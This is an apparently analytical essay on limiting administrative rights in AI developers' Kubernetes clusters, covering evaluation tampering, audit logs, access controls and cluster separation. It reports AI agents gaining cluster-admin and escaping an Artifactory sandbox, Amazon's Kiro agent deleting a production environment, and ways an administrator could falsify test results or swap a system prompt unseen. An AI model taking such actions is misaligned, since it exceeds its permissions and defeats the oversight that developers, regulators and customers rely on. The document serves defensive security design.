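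xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes, and to add checks so that employees could no longer edit the prompt without review. The second promise matters more. Someone who can bypass review can also leave the published prompt alone and run a different one, and outsiders would see nothing wrong on GitHub. The company would need software that regularly compares the running prompt with the approved version. There was also reason to doubt its earlier safeguards, since xAI had blamed a similar incident in February on an unauthorised change, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

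Users noticed the May change quickly because it was so crude. An instruction to recommend one company's products slightly more often would have been much harder to notice. In the example cluster, the coding agent could add such an instruction with the "edit" role in the serving namespace if the prompt were stored in a ConfigMap there. The model's weights would still match their fingerprint, so checking only the weights would not detect the change.

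### When a test result is evidence

A false test result can be harder to notice than poisoned data or an altered prompt because it doesn't change what the model does. Read access can also make a test unreliable. If the tasks and answers leak into training data, a model may pass because it has memorized the answers, and the developer might find out only by writing new tasks.

The argument for keeping test results out of an administrator's control goes as follows:

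1. A test result is evidence about a model only if a different model would probably have produced a different result.
2. If someone who benefits from a certain result can produce it undetected, that result may appear no matter what the model is like.
3. A role that controls the model, the grader and the logs can do this. Its holder can substitute another model, change the scoring or edit the answers, then remove the traces.
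4. Some holders of the role usually benefit from a particular result, for instance because it would let them release the model sooner.
5. Someone who sees only the final report can't tell whether this has happened.

A test result that an administrator could have falsified is still evidence, because most administrators don't falsify tests. The possibility of tampering weakens it, and how much depends on how likely tampering is.

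Suppose a test correctly reports a safe model as safe 95% of the time and wrongly reports a dangerous one as safe 5% of the time. Let *t* be the chance that someone secretly turns an unwelcome "dangerous" result into "safe". The strength of a "safe" report is then the probability of getting it from a safe model divided by the probability of getting it from a dangerous one:

(0.95 + 0.05*t*) / (0.05 + 0.95*t*)

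With no tampering, this ratio is 19, so a "safe" report should multiply a reader's odds that the model is safe by 19. If *t* is 1%, the ratio falls to about 16, and at 10% it is less than 7. At 100%, it is 1, so the report should leave those odds unchanged.

So the role can weaken a result even if nobody abuses it. The developer's staff may know that *t* was zero, but a regulator or customer has to estimate it, and the developer can offer them little evidence if the same role could have edited every record of the test.

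### Nine records out of 400

Tampering doesn't have to be extensive to matter. Suppose the evaluator tests for a dangerous ability with 400 tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 20% of them. The model passes 88 tasks, or 22%. If someone changes nine of those passes to failures, the report shows 79 passes, or 19.75%, and the developer can release the model without the safeguards. (Changing eight would leave it at exactly 20%.)

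A reviewer who rechecked 20 of the 400 records at random would have about a 63% chance of missing all nine changes. Rechecking 100 would reduce this to about 7%. Both figures assume that the reviewer has the model's original answers and a sound grader. If the administrator could edit the answers too, the reviewer might recheck all 400 records and find none of the changes.

### Trusted staff and later replication

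One objection is that developers already trust their administrators with far more than test scores, and few people would falsify a safety test. For everyday research, this is a good reason to skip elaborate controls. A team comparing two versions of a dataset gains nothing by falsifying its own results.

Trust in the administrators is a weaker reason to accept the risks of this role when a result determines whether a company may release a model. Administrators are then under more pressure, and outsiders who rely on the result have no personal basis for trusting them. Others can also use the role. Someone may steal an administrator's credentials, and in July 2026 the programs under test gained administrative rights.

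Colleagues can also misjudge each other. The former ByteDance colleagues allege that the intern, who was developing an image generator, gave the team a false model to try every day. They say they later discovered that it was PixArt, an existing open-source model. By their account, the engineers who installed the software couldn't inspect it, and it added the word "City" to every request to make its results hard to compare with PixArt's. Testers wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background, but did not guess the reason.

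No public technical evidence supports this allegation, so it can't show that such fraud happens, but it does describe a realistic weakness. The testers were honest and could score the pictures as they liked, but that wouldn't help if one person controlled which model they were testing.

Repeating the test later would expose a large fraud, such as a reported score of 5% for a model that really passes 22% of tasks. It is a poor way to detect changes to nine records, because a model's answers vary between runs. If the model had an independent 22% chance of passing each task, an honest repeat would fall below the threshold about 15% of the time. Two honest runs could easily differ by nine passes, so someone who repeated the test and got 88 could not accuse anyone of changing the original 79.

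A replicator who uses the same altered grader or task files will repeat the error. Outsiders often can't get the weights, so they have to test whatever model the developer serves. If replication comes after the release, customers will already have been using the model without the safeguards.

The developer only has to make tampering hard to hide, not impossible. Here, the evaluation job could send each answer and score to a log outside the administrator's control as soon as the grader produced them. Anyone could then see that the log shows 88 passes and the report shows 79. The log would also need fingerprints of the checkpoint and the grader, because otherwise an accurate log could still contain results from the wrong model or a rigged grader.

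## Granting, limiting and recording administrative rights

When one person controls a model, its test and the records of both, it is usually the result of a series of small, reasonable grants of administrative rights, and rarely of a deliberate decision by the organisation. Organisations can limit such roles in several established ways, but most of these move the power to another person or program, which then needs limits too.

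### Why organisations grant broad rights

Suppose a fault in the example cluster stops a large training run at night, and the engineer on call lacks a permission needed for the repair. Finding out which permission is missing could take an hour, while cluster-admin will certainly work. The engineer gets cluster-admin, the run resumes, and the next day nobody has a pressing reason to remove the binding. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) calls such permanent rights standing privileges, and attributes them to the difficulty of updating people's access automatically as circumstances change.

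Installing third-party software can also grant broader rights than a cluster needs. Developers want their software to work on every customer's cluster, so its default roles often cover features that a particular customer never uses. *KubeKeeper*, by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, gives the example of ingress-nginx, a traffic router that runs on more than 40% of Kubernetes clusters. By default it could read every secret in the cluster, so a flaw that let attackers run code in it exposed all of those secrets.

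It may be unclear who is responsible for a right once it has been granted. Kubernetes has no central directory of identities (Palo Alto Networks, *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible*, 2025). An administrator who finds an old service account may not know who set it up or what would break without it. It is safer for the administrator to leave the account alone, but this puts the cluster at risk because the account keeps its rights.

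Narrow roles also take work to write. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) note in *Permissions on the Loose* that Amazon's storage service alone has 106 actions. A developer can list the two or three that a program needs, or permit all 106 with one wildcard.

*KubeGuard* (2025) uses a language model to narrow roles based on logs of what an application does. The logs may omit rare tasks, such as restoring a backup, and the new role would then block them. Cesarano and Natella used audit logs to work out the minimum roles for five applications, but those roles blocked none of the known exploits and dangerous settings they tried. The attacks relied on settings that the applications didn't need, but RBAC can't forbid a setting within a type of request that it permits.

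### How common excess rights are

Rostamipoor and colleagues scanned the installation files of Kubernetes applications for permissions that could expose secrets. *EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared what each application's code does with the permissions it requests. Yeboah-Duako and Datta made a similar comparison for programs on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) uses data from organisations' cloud accounts.

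| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rostamipoor and colleagues | 498 Kubernetes applications | 202 (41%) had excess permissions that could expose secrets |
| Gu and colleagues | 108 third-party Kubernetes applications | 50 (46%) had excess permissions that an attacker could exploit |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 789 open-source Lambda applications | 47.7% had permissions they didn't need |
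| Tenable | Cloud accounts, number not stated | 52% of software identities and 37% of human ones had critical excess permissions |

The Lambda applications had an average of 419 permissions and needed 1.55. That average is misleading because more than half the applications had no excess permissions, and wildcards account for most of the rest. Applications with one policy for all their functions had an overprivilege ratio of about 96, compared with 3.6 for those with a policy for each function. This is a good argument against letting all the pods in a namespace share one service account.

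Tenable also found that 73% of the roles for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, were inactive. Tenable sells software that finds such roles, so it may have an interest in reporting a high figure, but deleting inactive roles takes little effort even if the true figure is lower. These studies measure opportunities for misuse, not actual misuse, and none of them sampled AI developers' own clusters. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 31% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause.

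### Rights for a limited time

Instead of giving the engineer a permanent role, an organisation can grant it on request:

1. The engineer asks for a role in a particular namespace for, say, two hours, and gives the number of the fault report.
2. A colleague or an automatic rule approves the request.
3. An access service creates the binding.
4. After two hours, the service deletes it.

If an administrator needs cluster-admin for two hours a week, granting it only during approved sessions removes it for about 99% of the time. Someone who steals the administrator's password on a random day will probably get very little access. The protection is much weaker against an intruder who is already on the administrator's computer and can wait for the next approved session.

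Kubernetes bindings have no expiry date, so if the access service fails before step 4, the engineer keeps the role. A temporary administrator can also create access that outlasts the grant, such as another binding or a token for a powerful service account. The organisation should therefore compare the cluster's bindings before and after each session and keep temporary grants of cluster-admin rare. The access service needs the right to create bindings, which makes it as attractive a target as the administrators it replaces.

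Strict approval rules can also lock everyone out. Microsoft describes how this can happen in Entra, its login system. If every administrator has to request activation and only other administrators can approve requests, nobody can approve the first one.

### Sealed emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts with permanent administrative rights and using them only when normal access fails. Their credentials should be stored in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts should use a different login method from the administrators' everyday accounts, so that one outage can't disable both. Each use should trigger an alert to other administrators, followed by a review of whether it was justified and what the person did.

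Emergency access accounts can fail because nobody uses them. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that doesn't test them may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired. It recommends running a drill at least every 90 days and changing safe combinations whenever someone with access leaves.

Emergency access can also fail because people use it too much. The book chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, warns that emergency access becomes routine without careful review. At Google, each team reviews its own members' emergency sessions, since a colleague is well placed to notice when someone keeps opening a system they don't need. Repeated emergencies of the same kind are also a sign that the normal tools lack a necessary function.

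In Kubernetes, an emergency certificate that puts its holder in system:masters is hard to cancel, as described earlier. A certificate for an ordinary username with a cluster-admin binding is safer, because an administrator can disable it by deleting the binding. But it also stops working if someone deletes the binding by mistake, which is another reason for regular drills.

### Short-lived credentials for software

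A deployment pipeline has to authenticate without a person present, so developers have traditionally given it a stored key. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 30% of the AWS user accounts it examined had keys more than three years old.

With keyless login, the pipeline has no stored key to steal. When a run starts, the build platform signs a statement that identifies the pipeline and its code repository. The cloud provider checks the signature, looks up what that pipeline may do, and issues a short-lived credential. Datadog examined organisations that use the build platform GitHub Actions. Of those that use it with AWS, 54% relied only on keyless login, up from 37% in 2024. The figure was 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure.

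Short-lived credentials protect against old keys that leak through a log or a backup. They do little against someone who can run code in the pipeline, because the platform will give that code a new credential on every run. A careless rule can also let every branch of a repository obtain credentials, including unreviewed branches. A short-lived credential with cluster-admin rights still gives full control of the cluster until it expires. At Hugging Face, the agents gained cluster-admin well within the 24-hour life of the storage driver's tokens.

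### Approval by a second person

When a second person has to approve an administrative action, they can catch a mistake before it does damage, and a thief has to compromise two people instead of one. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the approver see the specific action whenever possible. A colleague can check a request to "replace the serving model with this checkpoint", but approving "give me cluster-admin for an hour" means trusting the requester with whatever they do in that hour.

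Approvers may find it hard to refuse a manager, a senior engineer or somebody standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent check a share of all approvals. They add that a system has little value if nobody feels able to refuse a request.

Two-person approval also fails if one attacker can act as both people. Colleagues often have identical, centrally managed computers, so a flaw that compromises one may compromise the other. For its riskiest operations, Google can require confirmation on a separate, more secure phone. This helps against a compromised computer, but it doesn't replace a second person, because the same user confirms the request. In a Kubernetes cluster, an auditor should also check that neither person's account can gain access to the other's through an escalation path.

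Some AI developers already use two-party authorisation. Anthropic listed it for access to model weights among its security measures in May 2025. Requiring it for every job would waste time, but releasing a model, changing a grader and granting administrative rights are rare enough that the delay should be tolerable.

### Changes through a reviewed repository

An organisation can remove almost all human write access to a cluster by keeping a description of the cluster in a code repository. An administrator proposes a change to the description, a colleague reviews it, and a pipeline applies it. The repository records who proposed and approved each change.

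But the pipeline now needs all the rights that the administrators gave up. Anyone who can approve their own change, edit the pipeline's instructions or steal its token can use those rights. Barrett and colleagues give the example of automation that logs in to web servers to update their settings. If the automation has general access to the machines, anyone who steals its credentials can take over every server.

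One solution is to have someone other than the automation sign each change. In the example cluster, reviewers could sign each approved object with keys that the pipeline doesn't have, and an admission module could refuse anything unsigned. A thief with the pipeline's token could then apply only changes that people had approved. Each signature should also have an expiry date or sequence number, so that the thief can't restore an old approved version with a known flaw. Admission control doesn't check reads, so the pipeline's role shouldn't let it read secrets it doesn't need.

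### The theft from a cryptocurrency exchange

In mid-2025, attackers used a pipeline's rights to steal millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from an unnamed exchange. Unit 42, which observed the intrusion, links it to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus.

The attackers first tricked a developer into giving them access to the developer's workstation. The developer was logged in to the company's cloud with privileged access, so the attackers didn't need a password. They used the open session to start a pod in the production cluster, and the pod exposed the token of its service account.

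That account had broad rights and belonged to the system that deployed software and managed the cluster. The attackers used the account's token to list secrets, interact with workloads in several namespaces and install a backdoor in a production pod. They then moved into the exchange's cloud systems, collected more credentials there and reached its financial infrastructure.

The attackers followed the same kind of path as in the example cluster, where the right to start load tests in serving gave access to the pipeline and, through it, to everything else. Reviewing repository changes would not have stopped them, because the developer's session could create pods directly in production. Shorter-lived tokens, which Unit 42 recommends, might have made the theft harder, but the attackers could have collected new tokens as long as their pod was running. Two changes to permissions would have been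 more effective. If the developer's session had lacked the right to create pods in the same namespace as the pipeline's account, the attackers could not have used it to get the token, and if the account's role had been narrower, the token would not have given them access to the rest of the cluster.

Unit 42 also reports that alerts related to token theft in Kubernetes rose 282% between 2024 and 2025. This figure counts alerts rather than confirmed thefts, and most of the rise came in December 2025, when attackers were exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in web software. For January to November alone, the year-on-year rise was about 70%.

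### AI agents as administrators

An AI agent that repairs or changes a cluster needs an identity, and the organisation can choose among three arrangements.

| The agent acts as | What it may do | Whose name the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Everything the engineer may do | The engineer's |
| Itself | Whatever its own role permits, no matter who asks | The agent's |
| Itself, on an engineer's behalf | Only what both of them may do | Both |

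Letting an agent use the engineer's login requires no preparation, which is probably why it is popular. But the engineer may still have rights from an old project or a night-time emergency. The engineer seldom uses these rights and may not know about them, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try them within minutes.

A separate identity lets the administrator give the agent fewer rights. If the agent serves many people, though, it can become a confused deputy, because a junior engineer could ask it to do something that only a senior one may do. The third arrangement avoids this. For an agent *a*, an engineer *u* and an action *x*, the rule is:

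Allowed(*a* on behalf of *u*, *x*) = Allowed(*a*, *x*) and Allowed(*u*, *x*)

This is the best choice for agents with access to anything important. Constrained impersonation, the Kubernetes beta feature described earlier, comes close to it.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a system that lets AWS customers examine their costs was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also had not sought approval from a second person, which such changes normally required.

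Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

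The two accounts are mostly compatible. Amazon is right that the role made the deletion possible, and its remedy was sensible. However, the role doesn't explain the choice to delete a working environment, which few engineers would try as a first repair. It's also hard to accept Amazon's description of the AI tool's involvement as a "coincidence" if the tool inherited the engineer's permissions by design. The outage required both the access-control error and the agent's decision.

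The accounts conflict over a second incident. Employees described another outage involving an AI tool, and Amazon told the newspaper that the outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems or another part of the company.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for an Amazon meeting about outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

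Approval prompts built into the agent's own software, like Kiro's default, are weak because the user can approve without reading or turn them off. It is better to enforce approval at the API server, where an admission rule could refuse any deletion by the agent unless another person had approved deleting that particular object. This works only if the agent has its own identity, because the API server can't distinguish an agent using an engineer's login from the engineer.

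An agent can cause damage without deleting anything. It can stop a service by reducing its number of pods to zero, or destroy a checkpoint by overwriting it. It's easier to list what the agent may do without approval than to anticipate every way it could cause damage. A short list also means fewer approval prompts for routine work, so people are more likely to read the prompts that matter.

### Separation of duties as a constraint

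All these controls can be in place and still leave one identity with too much power. Separation of duties provides a test of the result. As before, Effective(*u*) stands for all the rights that identity *u* can reach. For every *u*:

- Effective(*u*) must not include both changing a model and changing its grader.
- Effective(*u*) must not include both performing a sensitive action and erasing the record of it.

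The original researcher broke both rules because the two grants described earlier let them obtain the administrator's rights. An auditor who checked only direct permissions would have approved the researcher, who had no direct rights in the evaluation namespace. The auditor should also count all of one person's accounts as a single identity, or an administrator could satisfy the constraint by using two accounts.

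The table applies this constraint to the example cluster. A dash means no direct access.

| Identity | Models and their data | Tasks and graders | Bindings | Outside log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Start jobs in data and training | – | – | – |
| AI coding agent | Start experiments and load tests in a namespace of its own | – | – | – |
| Deployment pipeline | Replace the model in serving with an approved checkpoint | – | – | – |
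| Evaluator | Read checkpoints | Run tests; change tasks and graders | – | – |
| Administrator, day to day | See status; request repairs | See status; request repairs | – | – |
| Model access service | – | – | Assign listed roles outside evaluation | – |
| Evaluation access service | – | – | Assign listed roles in evaluation | – |
| Log keeper | – | – | – | Read; decide how long to keep entries |
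| Sealed administrator account | Everything | Everything | Everything | – |

The coding agent moves out of the training namespace because anyone who can start pods there can use the namespace's other service accounts. The pipeline loses the right to create bindings. It installs a checkpoint only if the evaluator has signed the checkpoint's fingerprint, so a researcher can no longer use it to release an untested model.

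The administrator no longer has cluster-admin for daily work, and has a repair tool replace a broken node instead of logging in to it. Even the right to edit nodes would be risky. Rostamipoor and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls one node could use this right to mark all the others as unavailable, so that the scheduler places a privileged pod on the attacker's node.

The cluster has two access services because a single one could assign itself rights over both models and graders. Each can bind only certain roles in its own namespaces. The service account that an evaluation job uses to load a checkpoint must not be able to change graders or start other pods. Some checkpoint formats can run code when loaded, so a researcher could hide code in a checkpoint and have it run during the test.

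The sealed account breaks the first rule because upgrading the cluster's controllers and repairing the access services can require rights on both the training and evaluation sides. The organisation can limit the danger by requiring approval from one member of each team before anyone opens the account, and by repeating any important test that ran while it was open.

The roles in the table also don't restrict people who control the underlying machines. Anyone with root on the control plane's machines can bypass every role, and anyone with root on a node that runs both training and evaluation pods can interfere with both. Running evaluation on separate nodes solves the second problem but not the first, so the log has to be kept outside the cluster.

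### What an audit log contains

The API server can log every request it receives. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists what the log can show, including who made a request, when, from where and on which object. An administrator writes a policy that assigns each type of request one of four levels: record nothing, record only these basic facts, add the content of the request, or add the content of the response as well. The most detailed level is a poor choice for requests to read secrets, because it would copy the secrets into the log.

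Without an audit policy file, the API server keeps no audit log. Unit 42 warns that some clusters run this way, which leaves their owners unable to see the earliest stages of an intrusion. Even a complete audit log omits commands sent directly to a kubelet and what a program does inside its pod. If someone opens an interactive session, the log shows that the session began but not what the person typed. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record such sessions. They prefer small tools that each perform one action, because the log entry then describes exactly what happened.

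Another recommendation is to attach a fault report or customer case number to each sensitive action. Software can then check that the action matches the report or case, which is much harder with a free-text explanation.

### Keeping the log out of administrators' reach

Kubernetes can write the log to a file on the control plane's disk or send it to an outside service. A local file is useful for finding faults, but anyone who controls that machine can edit it. An outside service protects past entries if the cluster can add entries but not change or delete them, and if no cluster administrator manages the service. An intruder could still stop new entries from being sent, so the service should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving.

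By default, the API server holds log entries in a buffer of 10,000 before sending them to the outside logging service, and drops any that don't fit. If a cluster produces 1,000 entries a second and the service stops responding, the buffer fills in ten seconds. In a stricter mode, the API server refuses any request whose arrival it can't record, so a fault in the logging service can halt the cluster. The strict mode would be worth the interruptions for the evaluation namespace alone, but the setting applies to the whole API server. Most shared clusters will do better with a larger buffer, a local copy of the log and an alarm for dropped entries.

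### Shared credentials and attribution

An outside log shows only which credential someone used. If six administrators share an account, a logged change could have been made by any of them or by someone who stole the password. Each administrator can plausibly deny making the change, and the innocent ones can't prove they didn't. At Hugging Face, responders couldn't determine which cluster the intruder had stolen the connector credential from because the clusters shared it.

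The same problem arises when an agent borrows an engineer's login. After an outage like Amazon's, investigators would have to use other records to work out which actions were the agent's. Changes made by controllers are also hard to attribute, because the log records the controller that changed an object and not the tenant whose request led to the change. Investigators have to find the tenant's earlier request and match it to the change. Impersonation is easier to trace because the API server records both the original identity and the one it assumed.

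Microsoft advises against linking emergency accounts to individuals, so that they remain usable when someone leaves or is absent, but it also offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative that promotes accountability. For a cluster whose test results outsiders rely on, individual accounts are the better choice if there are enough administrators to cover absences. If a shared account is unavoidable, the organisation can require two people to open the safe that holds its credentials and record their names somewhere the account can't access.

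## How far to separate: namespaces, virtual clusters and separate clusters

Even with narrow roles and an outside log, the sealed administrator account in the example cluster still controls both the model and its graders, because someone must be able to repair the control plane they share. An organisation can remove this overlap only by dividing the cluster. That costs money, mostly in idle GPUs, and achieves little if the new clusters still depend on the same login system or package service.

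### Four designs

| Design | What tenants still share | What a cluster-admin can reach | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces in one cluster | Control plane, cluster-wide objects, controllers and usually nodes | Every tenant | Very little computing power, but a lot of careful configuration |
| A virtual cluster for each tenant | Nodes, and the host cluster that manages them | One tenant from a virtual cluster; every tenant from the host cluster | A small control plane for each tenant |
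| Separate clusters | The cloud account, and often storage, logins and packages | One tenant, unless a shared service leads further | A full set of control software and spare GPUs for each tenant |
| Separate clusters, cloud accounts and administrators | The cloud provider and some company-wide systems | One tenant, if nothing else connects them | The same, plus more administrators |

Namespaces add little overhead and let tenants' services call each other easily. Kubernetes guidance suggests treating excess permissions as a sign that a namespace contains too much. If a training job needs one password but its role exposes ten, the administrator can move the job and its password to a separate namespace. But namespaces cannot separate cluster-wide objects, so all teams have to agree on one version of each resource definition. Teams also share a control plane, so upgrading it affects all of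 them at once.

A virtual cluster gives a tenant its own API server, data store and controllers, while its pods run on shared nodes. When a tenant creates a pod:

1. The tenant's API server checks the request against the tenant's own roles and stores the pod.
2. A synchronisation controller copies the pod to the host cluster, which tenants normally can't access.
3. The host cluster's scheduler chooses a node, and the pod starts there.
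4. The synchronisation controller copies the pod's status back to the tenant's API server.

Suppose the training team and the evaluator each have a virtual cluster. If the administrator mistakenly binds "edit" to the coding agent across the training team's whole virtual cluster, the agent gains access only to that team's objects. The training team can also upgrade its "training job" type without affecting anyone else.

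Nodes shared between virtual clusters remain the weak point. A tenant with cluster-admin in a virtual cluster can delete any admission policy there, so the host cluster has to enforce the rule against privileged pods. Otherwise the tenant can start one and take over a shared node. According to the Kubernetes documentation, pods under different virtual control planes can't reach each other through Kubernetes networking, but administrators should test this, since the pods may be on the same machines. Anyone with cluster-admin on the host cluster can still reach every tenant's pods.

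Separate clusters with their own nodes solve this problem, but a tenant's cluster often has administrators from outside the tenant's team. According to a 2021 article by a Kubernetes working group, a central platform team in most companies may install security and monitoring software on every cluster and handle upgrades. The company may also create its clusters from a "management cluster". Whoever controls that cluster can usually change or delete the others, as can an administrator of the cloud account, who can copy disks and replace machines without a Kubernetes role.

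Separate cloud accounts with different administrators remove these routes too. The separation is still incomplete if the tenants share source code, staff laptops or an office network. If the same engineers run both accounts, an attacker who compromises one engineer gets access to both accounts.

### The cost of splitting a pool

Suppose four teams each need 400 GPUs a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, and their busy periods are independent. If each team has its own cluster sized for its peak, the company needs 1,600 GPUs.

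In a shared pool, the teams need 400 + 300*k* GPUs when *k* of them are at their peak. The probability of this is

C(4, *k*) × (1/4)^*k* × (3/4)^(4 − *k*),

where C(4, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* teams out of four.

| Teams at peak | GPUs needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 81/256 (31.6%) |
| 1 | 700 | 108/256 (42.2%) |
| 2 | 1,000 | 54/256 (21.1%) |
| 3 | 1,300 | 12/256 (4.7%) |
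| 4 | 1,600 | 1/256 (0.4%) |

A pool of 1,000 GPUs is too small only when three or more teams peak together. This happens 13/256 of the time, or about 5%, so some jobs have to wait on 18 or 19 days a year. In return, the company buys 600 fewer GPUs, which saves $18 million to $24 million on the chips alone at the price of $30,000 to $40,000 each given earlier. The teams need 700 GPUs on average, so they would use 44% of the GPUs in separate clusters and 68% of those in the pool.

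Partial splits lose some of this benefit. If the company splits its 1,000 GPUs into two pools of 500, each shared by two teams, at least one pool is too small about 12% of the time. If one team gets its own 400 GPUs and the other three share 900, the shared pool is too small less than 2% of the time, but the company has to buy 1,300 GPUs.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of pooling because it assumes that the teams' demands are independent, and teams in one company often have the same deadlines. If all four always peaked together, a pool of 1,000 GPUs would be too small a quarter of the time. But the calculation also leaves out one of the pool's main advantages, which is that a team can run larger jobs. A team with its own 400 GPUs can never run a job that needs 500, even if the other clusters are nearly idle, whereas in the pool it can use 700 whenever the other three teams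 need only 100 each.

### The price of a small evaluation cluster

These figures are a good argument against giving every team its own cluster, but a much weaker one against separating evaluation, which usually needs far fewer GPUs than training. Suppose the evaluators get a separate cluster of eight machines with eight GPUs each. Even if the main pool can't shrink, the 64 extra GPUs are only 11% of the 600 that pooling saved, and they cost about $1.9 million to $2.6 million.

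The administrators may cost more than the chips. If the cluster needs two more engineers at $300,000 a year each, they will cost $2.4 million over four years. At $35,000 per GPU, the chips and engineers together would cost about $4.6 million, so the company would keep nearly four-fifths of the $21 million it saved by pooling.

The result is different for a small company. If all the GPU numbers were a tenth as large, pooling would save about $2.1 million, less than the two engineers alone would cost. Such a company might do better to keep one cluster and pay an outside evaluator for its most important tests.

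A separate cluster has two further drawbacks. Evaluators are busiest just before a release, when 64 GPUs may not be enough, so the company may have to lend them machines from the pool and reinstall the software on each one before and after the loan. The evaluators also need a copy of the checkpoint, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. They could avoid making a copy by sending test questions over the network to a model in the training cluster, but then that cluster's administrators would control which model answered. For a test that decides whether to release a model, the extra copy is usually worth the risk if few people can read it.

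### Separate clusters with one administrator

The number of clusters says little about how many people or programs an attacker would have to compromise. A better measure uses the escalation paths described earlier. Let Admins(*i*) be every person and program that can obtain cluster-admin on cluster *i*, directly or through such a path. Two clusters have separate administration only if

Admins(1) ∩ Admins(2) = ∅,

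which means that the two sets have no member in common. If a shared service belongs to both, the clusters form a single administrative domain, even if they have different names, nodes and networks.

Hugging Face's connector belonged to many such sets. OpenAI reports that an agent used the connector's credential to list about 54 Kubernetes clusters. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere."

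A shared credential of this kind can make more clusters worse than fewer. Suppose 50 clusters each contain a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance per year that an intruder reads its secrets. The chance that someone gains control of all 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40% a year. With a different credential for each cluster, intruders would get in just as often, but each would normally gain control of only one cluster. (One large cluster would probably have more than a 1% chance of a break-in, since it would run more software, but it would need to be a very careless place to reach 40%.)

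A shared login system can have the same effect without any stolen credential. If every cluster gives cluster-admin to a "platform administrators" group, anyone who can add members to that group can become an administrator of every cluster. The evaluation cluster could instead grant its roles to a group that only the evaluation team manages. The login system's administrators could still reset passwords or change the group's members, so an evaluation cluster that must be protected from them needs its own login system.

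Clusters that share a package service are connected through it. Anyone who controls the service can send altered software to all of them, and a program in any of them can attack the service. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked the package service, Artifactory, from their sandboxes. On 19 July they escaped from an Artifactory container and became root on a node that was already connected to the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure, so their sandboxes did not need a direct connection to it.

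Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of segregation, since OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one component with network access. Horatau compares it with web browsers, whose developers assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox. The criticism of the design is fair, but it's hard to agree that the case isn't about AI when hundreds of agents shared their discoveries and found previously unknown flaws in the service. A shared component that was safe enough for ordinary research jobs may not be safe against agents working together in this way.

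Sharing a service doesn't always join two clusters in this way. For example, a dashboard that can only count idle GPUs can safely connect to both. An auditor has to check what each shared service may do in each cluster, who can change it, and what an intruder could reach from the machine that runs the service.

### OpenAI's new research environment

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* together with its plan for preventing a repeat. The plan assumes that an attacker may take over a workload, a supporting service or a node through an unknown flaw, and is designed to keep the damage from spreading. Under the plan, even an intruder who controls an entire cluster should have few or no ways out of it.

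- **Virtual-machine sandboxes:** High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in a virtual machine that restricts its access to the host.
- **Two network layers:** The sandbox restricts what the code can contact, and the cluster's infrastructure enforces separate restrictions of its own. Further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, as agents did in July when they created load balancers.
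- **Supporting services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content.
- **Automated testing:** OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for flaws and test whether the boundaries hold. It wants this testing to become continuous, because a series of small changes can open a gap that nobody intended.

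Some of this was already in place. On 20 July, OpenAI required the affected research workloads to run in lightweight virtual machines and at first blocked all their outbound connections. Much of the rest was still under way in August.

The design addresses the weaknesses the agents exploited. Automated testing is also a sensible response to agents that try thousands of actions, although it can't prove that no gaps exist.

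OpenAI says much less about the people and programs that will administer all this. Its report doesn't state:

- who has cluster-admin on the research clusters, or how many people do;
- whether the same administrators control both network layers;
- whether evaluation has its own clusters, cloud accounts or administrators;
- whether anyone can switch off a boundary or a monitor alone;
- what permissions the automated testers have.

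The question about the network layers matters most for whether the layers are really independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose that one administrative role can turn off both, and that an attacker has a 0.5% chance of obtaining it. The probability of losing both layers rises to

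0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.51%,

about 50 times as high. Improving either layer would then make almost no difference, and the company should spend its effort on the role.

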